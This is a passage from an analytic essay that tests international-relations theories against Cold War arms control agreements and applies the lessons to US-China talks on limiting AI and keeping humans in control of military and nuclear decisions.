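A realist could reply that Britain is a US ally partly because both countries feared the Soviet Union, so power explains the friendship. Wendt could answer that the friendship outlived the Soviet Union. But even if he is right that states made their rivalries and can unmake them, the state that changes first takes a risk. Wendt does not suppose that two presidents can simply announce a new relationship, since a shared identity depends on what both sides expect, and expectations built up over decades are hard to change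 at a summit.

### How upheaval can open the way to agreement

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that a change of leader can help cooperation even if nobody knows whether the new leader is better. She studies domestic volatility, meaning political changes that might shift a state's foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests.

The doubts this raises on the other side can lead to an agreement in two ways. A state that expected to be cheated can take a risk on a closely monitored deal, as described under distrust. A state that was confident of its rival's restraint may have relied on an informal understanding, and once it has doubts it can hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring.

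An invented example shows why the monitoring differs. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state and competition is worth 2. If the rival cheats, the state gets 0 under an informal understanding, 1 with light monitoring and 1.8 with intrusive monitoring, because the state can respond sooner. Light monitoring reduces the state's payoff by 0.2 and intrusive monitoring reduces it by 0.6, partly because it exposes secrets.

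| Chance that the rival complies | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intrusive monitoring | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | **3.80** | 3.65 | 3.29 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.80 | **2.90** | 2.74 | 2 |
| 45% | 1.80 | 2.15 | **2.19** | 2 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.42 | **2** |

A state without a formal agreement can come to want one when its confidence that the other side will comply either falls or rises. If its estimate falls from 95% to 70%, it still expects compliance, so it wants only light safeguards against cheating. If its estimate rises from 10% to 45%, it still thinks cheating is more likely than not, so it accepts more burdensome safeguards.

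Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements between adversaries since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She tested the book's argument in the 2014 dissertation on which it builds, using agreements from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other causes, she found that both leadership changes and public unrest made agreements more likely, and that their effect on monitoring depended on the states' earlier relationship, as she expected.

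The INF Treaty is her main example of a state taking a risk. American officials were unsure of Gorbachev's intentions, and Soviet officials had doubts too. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, and probably wondered whether a weakened president would now accept real limits.

Vaynman's view seems to conflict with that of Wheeler and colleagues, who credit trust rather than doubt. But a rise from 10% to 45% increases both trust and doubt, so it is hard to use the INF Treaty to distinguish the two theories. The hedging cases are a better test, because in them a state signs a formal agreement after becoming less confident in its rival. Vaynman includes the Lahore Declaration, which India and Pakistan signed in 1999 after a modest thaw and changes of government in both countries.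 The declaration may be good evidence about why states sign agreements, but it didn't prevent the two countries from fighting at Kargil within months.

If Washington and Beijing each expect the other to cheat, they are in the position the superpowers were in before 1985. A political upheaval in either country could then make a limit on AI worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring. Such monitoring is especially dangerous when the technology is AI. Light monitoring would be enough for a measure that each side already expected the other to respect, such as a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches.

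### Gorbachev or Soviet decline

Gorbachev signed what Savranskaya and Blanton call a "hugely unequal" treaty, which seems at first to contradict Grieco's rule about what states will agree to. Soviet negotiators had traditionally insisted on equal numbers, but Gorbachev accepted much larger cuts than the Americans made and gave up the Oka, an advanced missile that his generals wanted to keep. He also promoted allies who shared his views. Woodworth likewise thinks the treaty would have been impossible without strong leadership, because Gorbachev had to overcome the Politburo, the armed forces and the civilian bureaucracy.

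Counting missiles may make the deal look more unequal than it was. The American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could strike Soviet territory at short notice, and Gorbachev called them "a gun pressed to our temple". The Soviet missiles traded for them threatened Western Europe but could not reach Washington. A realist could therefore say that Moscow gave up more weapons but removed a greater danger to itself. American specialists thought the Soviets overestimated the Pershing's range and accuracy, so even the realist explanation depends partly on what Soviet leaders believed.

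The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth go further in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000–01). They argue that the Soviet economy had been falling behind since the 1970s, and that the cost of the armed forces and of supporting allies made this worse. In their view, this decline made retreat attractive even to people who did not share Gorbachev's ideas. Those ideas were themselves largely a response to decline, they argue, and another leader would sooner or later have made similar concessions.

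There is also good evidence that Soviet interests shaped Gorbachev's arms control policy. Gorbachev thought the arms race was devastating the economy, and many of the more progressive Soviet officials agreed. His January 1986 proposal to abolish all nuclear weapons came from the General Staff under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, and Gorbachev's reforming advisers later distrusted it for that reason. The plan would have served Soviet interests by removing the American Pershing missiles while leaving the Soviet Union with its advantage in conventional forces.

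One way to separate the explanations is to compare what Gorbachev conceded with what his colleagues would have conceded. If the conservatives were ready to offer the same terms, Soviet decline is enough to explain the treaty. If they wanted no cuts at all, Gorbachev explains most of it. The evidence so far falls between these cases, because the General Staff proposed large cuts and Gorbachev went beyond what Akhromeyev had intended. The General Staff's archives, which are still closed, would show more about how far it was willing to go.

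Soviet decline was gradual, but policy changed within two years of a new leader taking office, which favours leadership as the explanation. However, three ailing leaders in a row had left Moscow unable to respond to its problems, so almost any healthy successor might have changed course. Comparisons with other poor and overstretched states would show whether decline usually leads to restraint. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite a tiny economy, which suggests that it does not have to.

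If economic pressure produced the INF Treaty, American restrictions on China's access to chips might eventually make Beijing more willing to accept limits on AI. But the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin thought Reagan's early belligerence backfired, and Moscow did walk out of the talks in 1983. Economic decline may have given Soviet leaders a reason to want out of the arms race without determining whether they would seek a treaty.

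### Realists who give leaders a role

Some realists accept most of this. Gideon Rose (1998) coined the term "neoclassical realism" for work that treats a state's relative power as the main influence on its foreign policy, but holds that the effect of power depends on how leaders perceive it and on the state's ability to raise money and soldiers. A neoclassical realist would say that Soviet decline pushed Moscow towards retreat, and that Gorbachev decided how fast and on what terms.

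Yan Xuetong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives leaders a larger role. In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), he treats a state's capability as the sum of its military, economic and cultural resources, multiplied by the quality of its political leadership. For example, a state with resources of 80 and a leadership score of 0.9 has more capability (72) than a state with resources of 100 and a leadership score of 0.6 (60). He calls his theory "moral realism". By morality he mainly means that a government keeps its promises and treats other states fairly, which he thinks wins it followers.

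Moral realism suggests a selfish reason for a great power to honour an AI agreement. If third countries are choosing between American and Chinese technology, the government that keeps its word may gain more from their trust than from cheating. The argument is weaker if cheating is secret or would win a decisive lead.

Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik complained in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999) that realists who add beliefs and domestic politics are borrowing from rival theories while still calling themselves realists. Whether the additions can be proved wrong matters more than the label. If someone explains every AI agreement by saying that leaders understood their position, and every refusal by saying that they misread it, no event could count against the explanation. Yan's theory has the same problem if we judge leadership only after seeing which state rose.

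Kreps and colleagues do better, because they predict which leaders will have to concede more to win ratification. Someone who adds leaders to a realist theory could likewise predict a 20% chance of a verified AI limit if a hawkish president faces a new Chinese leader, and a 2% chance otherwise. That prediction would be hard to test on AI alone, but researchers could check the same pattern against older arms agreements.

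Neoclassical realism also suggests that a deal that depended on particular leaders should weaken after they leave, if the balance of power no longer supports it. By 2007, Russian military leaders wanted to leave the INF Treaty so that they could aim the missiles it banned at neighbours such as China (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). The treaty lasted until 2019, more than 27 years after the Soviet Union collapsed. An AI agreement that lasted half as long would give governments a good deal of time to prepare.

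## What past cooperation between rival powers shows

The theories disagree about which deals rivals will make, on what terms, and how long those deals will last.

| Theory | Which deals rivals make | On what terms | When the deals end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism: little sacrifice | Those that give up little power, information or freedom of action | Terms hardly matter | When keeping the deal starts to require a real sacrifice |
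| Realism: balanced terms | Costly ones too, if each side can check the other | In line with the balance of power | When the balance shifts |
| Institutionalism | Those where both sides expect to deal with each other for years and can detect cheating | Any that leave both better off | When future dealings lose their value. Until then, deals can outlast a shift in power |
| Leaders and domestic politics | Those that particular leaders want and can get approved | Terms that satisfy opponents at home | When leaders or coalitions change |
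| Constructivism | Those between states that have stopped seeing each other as enemies | Terms that both regard as fair | When the relationship turns hostile again |

If both sides keep a deal that requires little of them and benefits them about equally, that is consistent with almost every row of the table, so it is weak evidence for any one row. Deals are more informative if they required real sacrifices, favored one side, or lasted through a change in power or leadership.

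### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officials sometimes needed half a day to transmit, decode and translate a letter between Moscow and Washington. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. Each side supplied the coding tapes for its own messages, so neither had to show the other its best ciphers. Operators tested the line every hour. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967.

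Both governments gained about equally from the hotline and gave up almost nothing. A leader could still lie on it or ignore it, so there was almost no promise to break. Every theory can explain the hotline except possibly constructivism, which may have trouble because the two states were certainly still enemies.

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews shadowed each other's ships at close range, aimed guns at them and flew low over their decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of one another, banned mock attacks and set out warning signals. The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused because it would have hampered their surveillance.

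Under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, each captain could see whether the other side was complying and could respond at once. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances in the Senate. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop. In 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off the Crimean coast.

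The 1972 agreement between the US and Soviet navies on incidents at sea fits institutionalism best. General rules against collisions already existed but had not stopped the two navies from harassing each other. The agreement added a shared list of forbidden acts and a yearly meeting at which officers had to account for breaches. A realist can fairly reply that neither navy lost any strength. This explains why the deal was possible, but not why captains behaved better afterwards.

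### Smallpox and nuclear locks

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. An American epidemiologist, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States provided money, staff and more vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. International commissions then visited many countries to confirm that the disease was gone. Their work required access to villages and clinics but not to military bases.

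Smallpox eradication let all countries stop vaccinating, a gain that could be exploited militarily even though it had looked impossible to turn into force. Populations became more vulnerable every year as vaccination ended, and the Soviet Union was secretly preparing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the military had ordered an annual stockpile of 20 tons. Governments do not seem to have held back from eradication out of fear of this, which suggests that they worry little about relative gains when a benefit looks purely humanitarian, though perhaps they should have worried slightly more in this case.

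The United States also helped the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons safety. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s it shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. It had selfish reasons to help, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. The United States could not check whether the Soviets fitted the devices, but it had not sacrificed anything that depended on their doing so. This is close to what Glaser means by cooperation as self-help.

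Help of this kind is harder to give when the device is complicated. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex technologies require close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. An official can explain the idea of a lock in a speech, but fitting an advanced one would require engineers from one country to discuss the insides of the other's warheads. A leading AI developer might similarly publish a simple safeguard but hesitate to help a rival build a complicated one into its models.

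### The 1963 test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union first tried to ban all nuclear tests. An underground test can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspections. By early 1963 they were asking for seven a year and the Soviets were offering three. The two governments stopped trying to ban underground tests and, with Britain, banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each could detect from outside the other's territory.

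The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have kept the ban on tests in those places, although debris from some underground explosions drifted across borders. The treaty allowed underground testing, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before. President Kennedy had promised a vigorous programme of underground tests to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which benefited everyone, but did little to slow the arms race.

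The United States and the Soviet Union gained roughly equally from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, since the Soviet Union had tested larger bombs and the United States had more experience of testing underground. The little-sacrifice version of realism explains the outcome well. So does Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspections, since the parties banned only what they could monitor without admitting foreign inspectors. France and China, which were still developing their own weapons and would have made a real sacrifice, refused to sign.

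### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return, the nuclear states promised to share civilian technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Coe and Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), interpret the nonproliferation regime as collusion between the superpowers. Each might have liked some of its own friends to have the bomb but minded much more if the other's friends got it, so both did better by holding their friends back. The United States dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet that Moscow opposed because West Germany would have taken part. In 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site, and pressure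 from both superpowers and several other governments helped prevent a test.

The terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were very uneven between the nuclear states and everyone else, but fairly even between the United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote the first drafts. This fits Snidal's many-state model, in which a deal becomes more attractive because both partners gain an advantage over outsiders. The superpowers also avoided the danger of inspection, because the treaty did not require them to admit inspectors to their weapons plants.

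Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't account for the whole difference, since many countries didn't want the bomb or relied on an ally's. Iraq cheated, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, but very few members have built a weapon.

An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body at a time when only the United States had the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from other states. This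 contrast supports the balanced-terms version of realism. It also suggests that Washington and Beijing might agree to keep dangerous AI models from third parties before they agree to limit their own, though the third parties may resent it.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

In January 1967 Johnson wrote secretly to Kosygin about the pressure on him to build missile defences and more missiles that could penetrate Soviet defences. He expected the Soviet Union to respond in kind, so that both would face "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. In *No Losers*, Perkovich credits the letter with starting the process that led to the agreements Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972.

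The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union up to about 2,350 and the United States up to about 1,700. Read literally, Grieco's rule implies that the United States would have refused these terms. But the agreement left out much of the nuclear balance, including bombers, of which the United States had many more, and the number of warheads on each missile, where it was also ahead.

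SALT I limited the number of missile launchers the United States and the Soviet Union could have, which each side could check by satellite. Both countries broadly kept to the limits but continued to compete in areas the agreement did not restrict, including by fitting more warheads to their missiles. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) correctly stresses that Moscow sharply increased the number and lethality of its warheads after 1972, but the United States had been the first to deploy missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

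The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty went further than the SALT I interim agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on the same day. It allowed each side two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors at each, and they later cut the limit to one site. If neither side could shoot down a large attack, neither would need extra missiles to overwhelm the other's defences.

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer distinguishes three aims that governments pursue through arms control agreements: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that the Nixon administration combined all three in the ABM Treaty. An official who wanted to end the arms race and one who wanted to hold back Soviet missile defences could support the same text. The treaty is therefore poor evidence that either the American or the Soviet government had come to accept being vulnerable to missile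 attack.

The treaty also restricted where each side could build early-warning radars, which are large and take years to finish. In 1983 American satellites spotted one at a prohibited site near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. Eric Edelman, a former US defence official, writes in a brief for the think tank CSBA (2021) that correcting this record of noncompliance was a prerequisite for the agreements at the end of the Cold War. This is how institutionalists expect reputation to work. The slow construction also let Washington find the violation long before it could have changed the balance of power.

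The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived the hostility of the early 1980s and then the collapse of the Soviet Union. Although Russia was complying, the United States left in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. By then Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences for leaving. Institutionalism explains why the treaty lasted a decade longer than the balance of power that had produced it, while realism explains why the United States eventually left.

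Dodge points out that Moscow signed a treaty reducing its long-range weapons in the same year as the withdrawal, rather than responding with a build-up. But Russia could hardly have afforded a build-up in 2002, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons as his answer to American missile defence.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans a whole class of weapons, so its terms demanded a greater sacrifice than any limit on missiles. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States gave up almost nothing by signing. The Soviet Union violated the treaty and so gave up nothing.

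The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state with a complaint can take it to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, Moscow set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed anthrax, plague and other diseases for the armed forces. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

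The Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention supports the realist fear of cheating more strongly than any other case. It also shows that a gesture achieves little if the rival cannot verify it. Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons programme was the kind of gesture that Kydd recommends, but Alibek, who worked in the Soviet programme, wrote that he and his colleagues thought it was a trick and did not believe the American programme had really ended.

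What the Soviet Union gained is less clear. Weapons that nobody knew about could not deter anyone, and the programme never shifted the balance of power with the United States. The United States could accept a ban without verification because complying alone did it little harm.

### The end of New START

New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers, with another 100 launchers in reserve. It provided for up to 18 inspections a year. Both sides stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine.

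Here a dispute over a separate issue helped to wreck an arms treaty, although institutionalists usually regard such linkage between issues as a strength. China made similar use of linkage in 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

Russia seems to have stayed close to the limits even without inspections. The State Department found no large-scale activity above them, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the main limits for one more year. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days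 later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, took a tit-for-tat position, saying Russia would respect the limits without a treaty for as long as the United States did.

The American objection was largely about China. The US official Thomas DiNanno said in February that a treaty with only one nuclear power is "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL. He also complained that New START left out Russia's shorter-range weapons, in which Russia has a large advantage. China answered that the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first.

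Three rivals may be unable to find terms that all regard as balanced. If China built up to 1,550 deployed warheads, the United States would have 1,550 against a combined 3,100 for Russia and China. If the United States had 3,100 to match their combined total, Russia and China would each face twice as many warheads as they had. According to Perkovich, American officials think they must be able to deter both countries at once, but proponents of an American build-up have no plausible way to stop the others from countering it.

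The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the US and Russian arsenals could nearly double if both countries fully loaded every missile and bomber. The United States could put nuclear weapons on bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to its submarines would take many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles.

By October 2026 Russia and the United States had no agreed limits on their nuclear arsenals and were not in talks about new ones, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The article adds that some Cold War agreements remain in force, including one from 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, but that none of these limit arsenals. So the agreements that required little sacrifice have outlasted the arsenal limits, as the little-sacrifice version of realism predicts.

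Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it sets no limits. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers.

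The United States and China may have bargained over numbers. Trump said that morning that the Chinese were willing to stop their build-up but wanted the United States to cut 2,000 weapons. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission is weak evidence of a new policy, and Trump's account suggests that China still demands American cuts.

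Even cooperation that requires little sacrifice does not always last. In 2016 China and the United States opened a centre near Beijing for nuclear security, which means keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists. This work threatens neither country. Yet strategic competition has derailed official contact on the subject, according to the NTI, a non-profit organisation that held a meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026. A government that wants to show displeasure may suspend such contacts because it loses little by doing so. The little-sacrifice version of realism explains why rivals begin this kind of cooperation but does not account for how easily they can end it.

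### Why the record is hard to read

The agreements above include only those that governments made or seriously pursued. Suppose two rivals could have made 100 deals, 20 requiring small sacrifices and 80 requiring large ones, and that they signed 18 of the first kind and 4 of the second. A historian who studied only the 22 signed agreements would find that 18% required large sacrifices and might conclude that rivals make such sacrifices fairly often. But the rivals would have turned down 95% of the deals that required them. Some failures, such as the Baruch Plan, left extensive records. Many others presumably never got past a committee, or nobody proposed them because everyone knew they would be rejected.

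Compliance is misleading for a similar reason. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states may comply with treaties because they promised only what they would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little because states generally keep their treaties. They called an agreement "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would have, and argued that deeper agreements need more enforcement.

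Counting violations can make a less effective treaty look better than a more effective one. Suppose a country plans to build 1,000 missiles. If it signs a limit of 1,000 and keeps to it, it complies fully, but the treaty has changed nothing. If it signs a limit of 600 and builds 650, it violates the treaty, but the treaty has still prevented 350 missiles.

The Cold War cases fit this argument quite well. The superpowers complied closely with the test ban, which still allowed them to test underground. The Biological Weapons Convention required a much larger change from the Soviet Union and had almost no enforcement, and the Soviet Union violated it. The Incidents at Sea agreement is a partial exception, because captains changed their habits without any formal penalties, although each could retaliate immediately.

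The depth of the ABM Treaty is harder to judge. In 1969 the American missile defence programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. The United States later built the one site the treaty allowed and shut it down within months of completing it. Congress might have stopped a larger system even without a treaty, although an unrestricted Soviet programme might have changed senators' minds.

New START's expiry will provide some evidence of how much the treaty restrained the United States and Russia. The Federation of American Scientists writes that both governments planned their new weapons on the assumption that the limits would hold. If they add many warheads in the next few years, the treaty was probably restraining them. If they do not, the treaty may have restrained them little, or they may be slow to add warheads, or each may be holding back because the other is.

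Critics of arms control are prone to overestimate how often it fails. In the foreword to Dodge's study, Keith Payne describes the American record as one of almost constant failure. Scandals such as Sverdlovsk and Krasnoyarsk are easy to remember, while routine successes, such as two destroyers passing at a safe distance, go unreported.

### Gray's argument

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that states want weapons because they are in conflict, and that the same conflict makes it hardest for them to agree on arms control when they most need it. He thought they could reach agreements once the conflict eased, but would no longer need them.

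There is a good deal of evidence that arms control tends to succeed when relations between rival powers are improving. Edelman notes that its advocates look back on 1988 to 1998, when the Cold War ended, as its golden age. He adds that agreements became relatively easy once the ideological conflict had gone, and unravelled as relations with Russia worsened. The INF Treaty also fits this pattern, since relations had begun to improve before Reagan and Gorbachev signed it.

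The ABM Treaty is the strongest counterexample. On 8 May 1972, less than three weeks before the signing, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports. Soviet ships were using those ports, and American bombs had damaged several of the ships in April. The two governments were arming opposite sides in a major war, but they still agreed to limit missile defenses, which both had started to deploy. The treaty lasted through the Soviet war in Afghanistan and the nuclear scares of 1983.

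Gray's defenders could say that neither side wanted missile defence very badly, a reply that has some force given the Senate's doubts. They could also say that relations had already improved by 1972, but this makes his argument very hard to refute. If every agreement counts as proof that relations were good enough for one, no agreement could ever be evidence against him. Testing his claim would require a measure of hostility other than arms control, and acts such as mining a harbour seem a reasonable place to start.

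Perkovich argues that pursuing restraint can help improve relations between rivals, and that better relations in turn make restraint easier. Dodge rejects this view. The cases here do not settle the disagreement, because restraint and relations usually changed together.

Gray also had too narrow a view of when an agreement is needed, because governments can make agreements in good years that protect them in bad ones. The United States and the Soviet Union once had about 31,000 and 40,000 nuclear warheads, according to Perkovich, and the United States and Russia now each have a small fraction of that. They made many of the reductions when war between them seemed unlikely. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had far fewer warheads to threaten anyone with than the Soviet Union had in the 1980s. The hotline is a different kind of exception to Gray's view, because it is most useful when relations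 are at their worst.

### How far the record applies to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They commonly warn that AI changes much faster than nuclear technology, that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because a difference may show which methods from nuclear history will fail for AI.

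Governments that sign a treaty can bind their companies by law, so private ownership is less of an obstacle than it may seem. International inspectors already visit privately owned nuclear reactors and chemical plants. A bigger difference from past agreements is who understands the technology. The admirals who negotiated the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement commanded the ships. An American official negotiating a limit on AI would depend on companies to explain what the limit meant, and those companies would have a large financial interest in the answer. Beijing would also have to believe that Washington could control them. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat posed the opposite problem, because it was a military programme that passed as a civilian one.

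The speed of AI development is a more serious difference. More than five years passed between Johnson's letter to Kosygin and the agreements of 1972. If the computing power needed to train a given AI model halved every year, a ceiling proposed at the start of five years of talks would, by the end, allow models that had originally needed 32 times the permitted amount. Negotiators could lower the ceiling on a schedule, but they would first have to agree on how fast training methods were improving.

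Rules about conduct have stayed useful longer than rules about quantities. The US-Soviet hotline kept its purpose as it moved from teletype to satellite links and then to fax machines. A captain can obey the ban on mock attacks at sea whatever weapons his ship carries. Similarly, a duty to report AI accidents or a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches should stay meaningful longer than a cap on AI training, though neither would do much to slow an AI race.

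The last difference is that AI has no agreed unit to count. Missile negotiators did not have an ideal one either. SALT I counted launchers and ignored warheads. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, as Edelman points out. Governments accepted these compromises because they could check the counts.

Chips are the most obvious thing for an AI agreement to count, and many of the works in Hatz's review treat them as the counterpart of uranium. But Hatz notes a problem that has no nuclear parallel. Once a developer releases a trained model, others can copy it, so a country could stay well within its limit on chips and still obtain a dangerous system.

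Counting chips also doesn't show how much danger each one represents. The United States and the Soviet Union could argue for years over how to count warheads because, after Hiroshima, both knew what a single warhead would do to a city. Governments don't share an understanding of what an advanced AI model would do.

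## What the United States and China have agreed and refused on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on technology. Six months later President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

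Beijing probably moved further than Washington to make this statement. The United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, whereas China had long resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind. But neither government explained how the other could check its command systems, and the next formal talks on AI came almost two years later.

### Beijing and Washington

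Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described it in advance as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

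China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the new dialogue is part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead those talks, chaired the dialogue. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the earlier round treated AI as a matter of diplomacy and science, whereas the trade teams, which meet often and reliably, are likely to steer the new dialogue towards subjects such as export controls.

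Keohane would see an advantage in this arrangement because it makes linking AI to other issues easier. But a trade dispute could now stop the AI talks too, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

After the Washington summit, each government published its own list of results. The lists agree on the main points, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but differ in some details.

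| | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super Intelligence, which it says both leaders agreed to use | AI throughout, with no mention of a new name |
| Next session of the dialogue | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Military crisis communication | Not mentioned | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" |

The American wording comes from the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese wording from the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The differences matter little in themselves, but the two governments used different names for the technology in the week they supposedly agreed on one, and they will probably find it even harder to agree on what counts as an incident.

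### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. In the Chinese account, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

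The most important result became public a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement covers far more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But both governments put the Lima statement in writing, while the Shenzhen agreement rests on an American minister's account of a conversation. If a Chinese general ignored it, Beijing could say it had never promised anything so specific.

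### Did the dialogue meet, and does the channel work?

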